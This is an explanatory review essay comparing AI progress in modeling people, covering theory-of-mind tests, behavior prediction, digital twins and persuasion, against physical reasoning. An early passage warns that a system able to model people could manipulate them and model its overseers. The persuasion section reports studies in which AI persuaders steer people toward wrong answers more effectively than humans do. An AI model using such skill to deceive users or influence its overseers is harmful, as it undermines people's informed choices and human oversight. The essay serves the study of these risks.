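# Whether AI's ability to model people will outpace its ability to reason about the physical world

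## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one to be ahead?

Social modeling is the ability to represent what other people believe, want and feel, and to use that to predict or influence what they do. For example, a dinner host might guess that a friend has gone quiet because the talk of promotions hurt her after she missed one. Physical reasoning is the ability to work out how objects, bodies and spaces are arranged and what will happen to them. A diner uses it to guess that a cup balanced on a leaning stack of plates will fall. Researchers now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on both kinds of guess and on related actions, such as persuading someone or picking up a cup.

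The order in which AI systems acquire these abilities matters because a system that understands people can influence them through a screen, without a body. One worry is manipulation, which here means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. (Roboticists also use the word for handling objects.) Another worry is oversight, which means people checking, correcting and, if needed, stopping an AI system, because a system that can model people can also model its overseers. A system that was good with objects and poor with people would pose problems closer to those of heavy machinery.

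### The abilities and the systems

Social modeling covers inferring mental states, predicting behavior, persuading and negotiating. Psychologists call the first of these theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In their best-known test of it, a child hears that Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes away, and that someone then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble, and one who answers "the basket" has kept Sally's belief apart from the facts. Predicting behavior extends this to what people will choose, buy or say next. Persuading means changing people's attitudes, beliefs or actions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines negotiating as working with others toward goals that are misaligned or in conflict.

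On the physical side, spatial reasoning is judging position, shape, distance and how a scene looks from another viewpoint, such as whether the person across the table can see the handle of a mug. Intuitive physics is the everyday sense that objects persist, fall, collide, spill and support one another. Embodied control is choosing and carrying out a robot's movements to complete a task. Researchers can test the first two with pictures and questions, but testing embodied control requires a real or simulated robot. Timing also matters there, because the right movement made half a second late can still break a cup.

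The physical family is a looser grouping than the social one. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort human cognition into ten faculties. They put theory of mind, negotiation and persuasion together under social cognition, but they put spatial problems and intuitive physics under problem solving, and motor control under the generation of outputs. The OECD similarly rates AI in nine domains, with one scale for social interaction but separate scales for vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. A system could easily be strong in one part of the physical family and weak in another, so a single verdict on "the physical side" may hide important differences.

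The systems that take these tests include language models and vision-language models. A language model is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions; most people have used one as a chatbot. A vision-language model also takes images or video. Post-training is the training after the initial learning from text, and it shapes how a model behaves. Scale means the size of a model and the computing power used to train it.

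A robot policy is the program or trained model that controls what a robot does next. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes it as a mapping from current observations to future actions, usually a short run of movements at a time. One way to build a policy is to start with a vision-language model that has already learned from the web. Developers train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements alongside words or in place of them, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. RT-2, the first model of this type, expressed each movement in the same text units it used for sentences.

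General models can now also control robot arms. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November 2026) do this by planning the task and then writing and running control code. This makes the two families easier to compare in one respect, because the same model can take a test of social reasoning and a test of robot control. But it also makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the software around it. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

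### Scoring a system against people

Raw scores on two different tests do not compare. A model that gets 60% on a test with two options per question has done little better than a coin, while 60% with four options is a real achievement. The usual repair needs two reference points: the score that pure guessing would earn, and the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test under stated conditions. The human-normalized score is then

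(model score − chance score) ÷ (human score − chance score).

A human-normalized score sets guessing at 0 and the human average at 1. Suppose people average 95% on a four-option test and a model scores 60%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance and people are 70 points above it, which gives the model a normalized score of 35 ÷ 70 = 0.5. On a two-option test, where guessing would score 50%, the same results give 10 ÷ 45, or about 0.22.

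The measure comes from research on Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that 0 is the score of a program that plays at random, and that values above 1 suggest superhuman play. Game scores can rise far above the human level, but multiple-choice tests often leave little room above it. In the four-option example, a system that answered every question correctly would score 75 ÷ 70, or about 1.07, so the test could not show that any system was far better than people.

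Whether AI counts as ahead also depends heavily on which people set the baseline. Some Atari baselines came from professional game testers, who are harder to beat than casual players. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. They would then report the percentage of them that the system outperforms, which is more informative than a comparison with the average because it shows whether the system has passed the typical person or nearly everyone.

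Some of the abilities do not fit the formula. Persuasion studies usually report the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in people's agreement with a claim, in percentage points, compared with a control conversation. Robot experiments tend to report the share of attempts that succeed. Others report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. These units can't be converted into one another, so any comparison between the two families of abilities has to rest partly on judgment.

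### Four meanings of "ahead"

Someone who says that social modeling is ahead of physical reasoning might mean that it is closer to the human baseline now, is improving faster, will pass expert humans first, or will have significant effects in the world first. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose, for example, that a company tests each year's model on one social test and one physical test, both open-ended enough that experts can score well above the average person.

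| | Social test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalized score last year | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human-normalized score this year | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score of human experts | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Where the company uses the ability | A chat service with 100 million users | Twenty robots in one warehouse |

Social ability is closer to the human baseline today, at 0.80 against 0.60 for physical ability, but physical ability is improving three times as fast. If both trends continued in straight lines, the model would pass the physical experts in about 20 months and the social experts in six years. Social ability still matters first in practice, because it already reaches 100 million people, while the robots are in one warehouse.

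The race to expert level is the least reliable of these because it depends on which experts are chosen. If the physical experts were replaced with a more skilled group who score 2.50, the model would need a little over six years to catch them. It would then reach expert level on the social side first, although nothing about the model had changed. Importance in the world is also hard to judge from a score. It depends on price, reliability and how many people a system reaches, so a mediocre ability in very wide use can matter more than an excellent one in a laboratory.

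### How a test can mislead

All of this assumes that the scores measure what they appear to measure. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can fail to do this in several ways, and these failures may affect one family more than the other.

Once the tests for an ability are saturated, that ability will appear to have stopped improving even if it hasn't, which can distort a comparison of which ability is improving faster. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest observed. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical noise in that gap to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²). If the gap is half the noise, the index is about 0.78, which they class as high. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had high or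 very high saturation. Their definition deliberately leaves out human-level performance, because models can surpass people and still differ measurably from one another, or have similar scores while still well short of mastering the task.

The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Developers try to remove them, but most filters miss reworded versions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data is public. They found reworded equivalents of every problem in one programming test and of about three-quarters of the problems in another. They then trained models on such duplicates, at roughly the rate at which duplicates occur naturally. Scores on a test of multistep reasoning rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions whose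 own duplicates were not used in the training. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, though one of those tests was so hard for Olmo 3 that an unchanged score on it is weak evidence. None of this work concerned social or physical tests in particular. But the story of Sally and her marble has been in print since the 1980s, and it very likely appears many times in language models' training data.

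The way questions are selected can also push scores down. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer correctly. This guaranteed low scores at launch, which reflected the filter as well as the models' ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined this kind of filtering. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most of the models scored between 80 and 90%, but none scored above 45% after a strong model had filtered out the easy items. The ranking of the models became unstable, the model used as the filter tended to drop the most, and human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining items. Those models were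 small by current standards, but the effect comes from how the items were picked, and there is no reason to expect it to vanish with better models. If researchers write physical tests to expose failures and borrow social tests from child psychology, the gap between the two scores will partly reflect that difference in how the tests were chosen.

The human baseline tends to get the least care. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce tests with questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. To measure how much viewing conditions matter, the team gave people 960 such questions, each cut down to two options. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked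 got 81.0%. An imaginary model that scores 75% would have a human-normalized score of 1.48 against the first group and 0.81 against the second. Of the 20 real models compared, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

A careful protocol can also understate human ability. On a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score was about 99%, but the people Kang and colleagues tested scored 61% at best, probably because they could not zoom in. A claim that AI is "above human level" at reading a scene or a face is not very informative without the test conditions.

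### Influencing people and modeling them

Influencing someone is a different ability from modeling them, though the two are easily confused throughout the social side of this comparison. A person who wants to talk a friend into a vegan diet could find out whether the friend cares most about animals, the climate or time spent cooking, and argue accordingly. Or they could give the friend the same good speech they give everyone. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model might succeed at open-ended persuasion through stock arguments, rhetoric or facts that are new to the listener, with no sensitivity to what the listener thinks. To separate the two abilities, they built a task in which the listener is a program that ignores rhetoric and changes its choice only when it learns facts that bear on its own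 goals. In one version, the persuader has to discover those goals by asking.

Predicting people is also different from acting sensibly on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behavior to it. Their example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays Rock. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best strategy is to play Paper every time, for 1 point a round. A player who always predicts Rock but keeps choosing evenly among the three moves would get full marks on a written test of prediction, yet would average 0 points in the game. Riemer and colleagues measure this failure as regret, the reward from the best possible play minus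 the reward actually earned, which here averages 1 point a round.

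## Can AI systems work out what people think and predict what they will do?

By late 2026 the best language models could pass the belief tests that psychologists give to young children, and they did well on most questions about hints, sarcasm and emotion. They still made mistakes about who had seen or heard what, especially when a question asked what one person believed about another person's beliefs. There is good evidence that they can predict how large groups respond on average, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what a particular person will do.

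### A false-belief test, step by step

The story of Sally and her marble is one version of the false-belief test. Another uses a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A woman finds the bag, can't see inside, and reads the label. The respondent, who knows the bag holds popcorn, has to say what she believes is in it. The correct answer is "chocolate", because she has only the label to go on. Someone who answers from their own knowledge will say "popcorn". Children normally get this right from about the age of four or five.

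The psychologist Michal Kosinski wanted to rule out that language models had simply memorized such stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new ones. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. He made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent so that the woman could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but did not change its answer for the altered story.

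Newer models handle the standard versions almost perfectly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave Sally-type stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four got full marks when asked about one character's belief, and only Grok 3 mini lost marks when asked what one character believed about another's. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test is so famous. Some of the models remarked, while working through a story, that it was a classic false-belief test.

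### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Anna and Ben put a key in a drawer and Ben goes outside. Anna then moves the key to a jar. Ben sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him. They both know the key is in the jar, but Anna thinks Ben believes it is still in the drawer, because she doesn't know he saw her. A reader who works this out is reasoning about what Anna believes Ben thinks. Psychologists call this higher-order theory of mind, and each added mind raises the order by one.

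For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, an early study that drew a lot of attention, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven short stories about matters such as workplace rivalry and infidelity, each followed by true-or-false statements. The statements ranged from second to sixth order. The researchers counted the reader's own thought as the first order, which makes an ordinary false-belief test second-order. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement. GPT-4, tested in January 2024, got 88.6% of the mental-state statements right, compared with 90.4% for people. Since guessing would get 50%, GPT-4's human-normalized score is about 0.96.

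Their paper's best-known finding is that GPT-4 exceeded adults at sixth order, with 92.9% against 82.1%, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap is not significant by the paper's own statistical test, and at fifth order people did significantly better, with 98.2% against GPT-4's 82.1%. Each order had only 14 different statements, which each model judged under four conditions. Street and colleagues also used the majority answer to each statement as the human answer. A majority answer is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, so the overall result is somewhat more impressive than it looks.

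A deeper problem with counting the minds named in a question is that the count can overstate how much reasoning about minds the question requires. In a version of the key story where Ben never leaves the room and Anna moves the key in front of him, the question "Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is?" still names two people. But anyone who remembers where the key went last will get it right without separating Anna's view from Ben's.

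*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a measure. It breaks a question into parts, here "What does Anna think?" and "What does Anna think Ben thinks?", and finds the latest event that settles each part. The number of different events is the question's effective order. When Ben spies through the window, the move settles what Anna thinks, but the original placing settles what she thinks Ben thinks, so the effective order is two. If Ben instead stands beside her, the move settles both parts and the effective order is one.

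Many questions in existing tests are much easier than their labels suggest. In Hi-ToM, a well-known test of higher-order beliefs, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's true location, so a respondent who lost track of the nesting would often still be right.

In October 2026 the same team published HOPToM, a test with 1,000 open-ended main questions, each of which has its full effective order. They start counting with the first character, so their first order is Street and colleagues' second. Its results are among the few on models from the second half of 2026.

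| Share correct (%), from You and colleagues | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People did worse on the fourth-order questions, getting 6.7% right in a small pilot. The pilot used only three stories, and participants had to answer from memory without rereading them, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is five times as good as a person. But it suggests that people are unlikely to have an advantage at tracking deeply nested beliefs. Few social situations require anyone to track four nested beliefs that all differ. The drop between first and second order is more worrying, because ordinary tact often depends on knowing what one person thinks another has noticed.

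In the same experiments, models that got a nested question wrong often answered a shallower one, such as what Anna thinks instead of what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The team then had a model read the story once and write down, for each event, who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program looked up the answer from those notes. With this help, GPT-6 Sol got 90% of the fifth-order narrative questions right, against 44% when it reasoned step by step on its own. This suggests that the model could extract most of the relevant facts from the story, and that it failed at the deepest level largely because it combined them incorrectly.

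### What does a pass show?

Some researchers doubt that passing theory-of-mind tests, even consistently, would show that a language model has a theory of mind. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind is a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions. People use the same model to predict what someone will do and to explain what someone has done. A system might give humanlike answers to many stories without having such a model.

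They propose three criteria, none of which requires the model to resemble a human one. The model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It should be domain-general (they call this "abstract"), giving equivalent predictions in situations that differ only on the surface. And it should be consistent, so that if the system infers a desire from an action, it predicts the same action when given that desire.

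A test of coherence described a character called Jason, who stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. A sensible Jason would pick the box unless he thought it contained only fruit he disliked. GPT-4o passed the test. Across all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that took beliefs, desires and effort into account.

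They then rewrote the problem as a choice between two movies at a film festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, with genres in place of fruits and waiting in place of walking. Every combination in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, so a general theory should give matching predictions, with a correlation near 1. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 across the two versions. When it inferred mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18). It also failed the consistency test in both versions, because the mental states it inferred from an action often would not have led it to predict that action.

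The results are stronger evidence about GPT-4o than about language models in general, because the team tested only one version of that model, in November 2024. They compared it with fixed rules and did not have people do both tasks. Fifty steps and an 85-minute wait may be logically equivalent in the design, but they are not equally annoying, so a thoughtful person might well answer differently in the two worlds. GPT-4o's inconsistency within a single world is harder to explain this way.

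De Haan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of such failures. They treat acting as if one has a skill as the same as having it, and ask how reliably a model can find the right answer when the wording changes. They focused on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Like Ullman, they altered simple stories to try to mislead the models. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning turned on and 7 with it off. In one case without reasoning, Claude said that a man who had just put toys in a shoe box would believe it held shoes, because of the label he had written himself. Claude corrected itself immediately when asked to explain its answer.

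On this reading, the model could already solve the problem, and the odd wording misled it. That fits the self-correction well. But there were two altered stories that no model fully solved, even with reasoning. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Because the flower is on the suitcase, not in it, Adu will see it as soon as he returns. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, saying that this was a classic false-belief test. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room.

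Part of the disagreement is about words, since one side requires a unified theory and the other only reliable behavior. The two sides also disagree on an empirical question, which is how far success in familiar situations will carry over to unfamiliar ones. A system with a general theory of how minds work should cope with a new kind of situation on the first try, while one with many separate habits would do well where it had many training examples and be unpredictable elsewhere. The evidence so far on GPT-4o fits the second description better, and reasoning has clearly narrowed the gap since then. Running the fruit and film tests on a reasoning model would be a cheap way to find out by how much.

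### Keeping track of who knows what

Broader tests point to the same weakness. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 kinds of task from psychology into more than 8,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The Llama 2 models scored around 50%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Most scores on questions about emotions, desires and nonliteral language were between 80% and 95%, and scores on many questions from the older types of task were close to the maximum.

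Scores were far lower on judging what another person perceives, with a median of about 20%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models were probably drawn to a particular wrong answer, perhaps the scene as described rather than as the other person would see it. The human annotators agreed with one another on all of these questions. GPT-5.1 also scored 96% on recognizing hidden emotions, which children master late, but only 62% on a task they master early, judging whether someone knows what an object is based on whether they have looked at it.

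Tong and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first, which probably lowered the stronger models' scores. Even so, the models did worst on a social test when the social question depended on a spatial one, and the failures with the flower and the suitcase followed the same pattern. A system that can't work out what someone across the table can see will sometimes be wrong about what that person believes.

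Conversations raise a similar problem but don't require picturing a scene. FANToM, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of small talk in which people join late or leave and come back. Respondents must say what an absent person believes, who could answer a given question and who has a given piece of information. The strictest score gives credit only when every answer about a scenario is right. On that score, GPT-4 got 12.3 in 2023, while graduate students got 87.5.

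In a 2026 rerun of a fifth of the scenarios, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. If guessing would score roughly zero under such strict scoring, GPT-5.5's human-normalized score is about 0.77. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 said that a man knew about another man's volunteering in Ecuador, although the first man had joined the conversation after the story was over. Models also made the opposite error, counting people as informed only if they had explicitly said they were.

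Some of the remaining gap is due to the test. In one scenario, a speaker greets a woman called Nina by another woman's name, and the official answer ignores the possibility that he has confused the two women. A model that took this possibility seriously was marked wrong. In a discussion of such cases with readers, Lukas Frei suggested that these tests should also assess the reasoning behind an answer, which would show when a model had interpreted the situation differently but sensibly.

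*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tried to examine more directly the understanding behind models' answers. It asked models to read 895 short stories from an earlier test and list the relevant facts and everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It scored each list by F1, which penalizes both missing and invented beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 61.6 out of 100, although it answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened in his absence.

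The absolute scores deserve little weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only about 73 against ones that people had written. When the team replaced GPT-5 with a different model as the judge of whether two beliefs matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The order of difficulty stayed the same despite these changes. Models were better at extracting what happened than at identifying who believed it. When the researchers supplied the beliefs, models were weak at labeling them as private, shared or public.

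In the tests so far, the model is like a reader who has been told everything. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) puts it inside a game. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code such as 2-3-4 and gives three public hints, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob tries to guess the code, and so does Eve, who doesn't know the words but can study the hints and codes from earlier turns. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they survive eight turns. A good hint is clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, so Alice has to consider how each of them will interpret it.

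People were better at this than any model tested. Human pairs won 4 of 10 games against an AI Eve. When the researchers replayed those games with models playing Bob, Claude 3.7 won about 17%, and no other model won more than 7%. Ten games is a small sample of human play, but the misunderstandings also suggest that people were better.

More surprisingly, when asked as Alice to predict Eve's guess, Claude 3.7, o1 and most other models predicted that Eve would crack the code on nearly every turn. She actually did so on about half of them. The models made this prediction even on the first turn, when Eve has no information to use and one chance in 24 of being right. Telling them that Eve did not know the words made no difference. The point that Eve could only guess appeared only in the output of Llama 3.1-70B, an older model without special training in reasoning.

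People also make this mistake when they assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone, but it is odd that the newer models make it more. Llama was not better at everything, since it predicted Eve's exact guess less accurately than the other models did. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't describe the models of late 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that better reasoning brings better perspective-taking.

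### From beliefs to behavior

Knowing what someone believes is useful mainly for predicting what they will do, but a model can infer the belief and still fail to predict the action. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built SimpleToM to measure this gap. In a typical story, a can of chips in a shop has gone moldy, and Mary, who can't see inside the can, picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model must answer whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. GPT-4o could answer correctly that Mary didn't know about the mold and then judge her as if she did. It answered about 96% of the awareness questions correctly, but only about half of the behavior questions and 15% of the judgment questions, where guessing would score 50%.

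Games also test whether players act on their predictions, since a correct prediction earns no points otherwise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played two games against computer opponents. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how the player would adapt. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less when simply asked to choose.

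All three models did much better when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about level with people. All three improved even though only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being less predictable rather than from predicting well.

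The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names. The opponent played at one of three levels of sophistication. At the lowest it ignored the player's thinking, and at the highest it anticipated the player's attempts to predict its moves. GPT-5 adjusted to the different levels and did better than the human participants. This is better evidence of functional theory of mind than any written test. But the human players had three seconds for each move, and the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, whereas real people get bored, hold grudges and change their minds for reasons outside the game.

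### Crowds and individuals

Predicting a crowd is easier than predicting a person because individual quirks tend to cancel out. If 80% of voters support a measure, a forecaster who knows only that figure can predict the total almost exactly. The same forecaster can guess "yes" for every voter and be right 80% of the time without knowing which voters will say "no". A high rate of correct predictions about individuals therefore does not by itself show that a system knows anything specific to each person.

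Language models can predict how groups of people will respond in some survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. GPT-4 estimated how people with various demographic profiles would respond, and its averaged answers gave predictions for 476 effects. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that had not been published and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

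That is strong evidence that a language model can tell which messages will persuade the American public more than others, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell which people they will persuade.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a more ambitious attempt to predict choices. Centaur is a Llama model trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's choices so far. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It kept much of this advantage when the researchers changed the cover story or the structure of a task.

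The dispute over Centaur resembles the one over belief tests. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues objected that predicting human choices does not make Centaur a model of the human mind. When they gave it a memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. A model that captured how people think should share their limits. This is a serious objection to using Centaur to explain human thought, but it matters less for forecasting if the new situation is like those in the training data. Those were mostly short tasks with a few options and a clear payoff, such as choosing between two slot machines in a laboratory, and they are very different from decisions like choosing a career.

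A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a lot of information about a particular real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The twins matched the participants' answers on about 69% of questions from a long-running social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The ratio of the two figures is 0.85, which newspapers tended to report as 85% accuracy.

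Twins built without the interview, using only demographic facts such as age, sex and race, scored 0.71 on the same measure. So the two-hour interview added information about the individual, but the twins could get most of the headline score without it.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins across 19 studies on a wide range of subjects and found an even smaller benefit. The twins were about 75% accurate, but generic profiles based on demographics did just as well. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data did raise the correlation, so the twins captured some of the differences between people, but not much. This fits with research on persuasion, which found that tailoring a message to its reader adds little to its effect.

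Part of the shortfall may come from limited data rather than from the models. A survey or a two-hour interview leaves out most of a person's life, and a close friend working from the same transcript might not do much better. A company that holds years of someone's messages, purchases and chatbot conversations has far more data, and the studies of twins do not show how well a late-2026 model would predict that person.

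## Can AI systems change people's minds better than people can?

In text conversations with strangers, the best AI systems are now better at changing people's minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The evidence is strong, but it comes from paid surveys in which people had agreed to talk. A chatbot that inserted its arguments into everyday conversations had far less effect. Much of AI's lead also seems to come from how much it can write in a few minutes, so the lead is weaker evidence of skill at modeling people than it appears.

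### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should lower its voting age. Participants rate their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100, exchange messages with the chatbot for about ten minutes, and then rate the claim again. If the average rises from 40 to 54, the chatbot's arguments may not have caused the whole rise, because people sometimes change their answer when they are asked the same question twice. The researchers therefore randomly assign other participants to chat about something unrelated, such as gardening. If this control group's average rises from 40 to 42, the persuasive effect is 14 − 2 = 12 points.

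To compare AI with people, the researchers assign some participants to a human persuader, who argues for the same claim in the same chat window. Participants don't learn whether their partner is a person or an AI. The result depends heavily on who the human persuaders are and how hard they try.

The result also depends on the measure. Some researchers count the share of people who end up supporting a policy instead of averaging the ratings, and the two figures can't be compared directly. If everyone moved from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale, the average would rise by 10 points, but the share of people above the midpoint would rise by 100 percentage points.

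### From even with people to ahead of experts

Early comparisons of language models with human persuaders had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that found the models more persuasive with others that found them less persuasive, and differences in context explained much of the disagreement. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as experienced debaters, with independent raters judging it the winner of 51.2% of its 100 debates.

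Many of the human persuaders in early studies had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers more for correct answers to two-option questions, and paid human persuaders more for steering quiz takers to an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader and 59.9% of the time with a person. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a person.

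Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its persuasiveness fell by about a point with each additional question. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterward, whereas the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead.

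In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders argued for ten positions on UK policy, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to rely on information.

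| Human persuaders in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
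| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Yet no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

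Coaching barely helped the debaters. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

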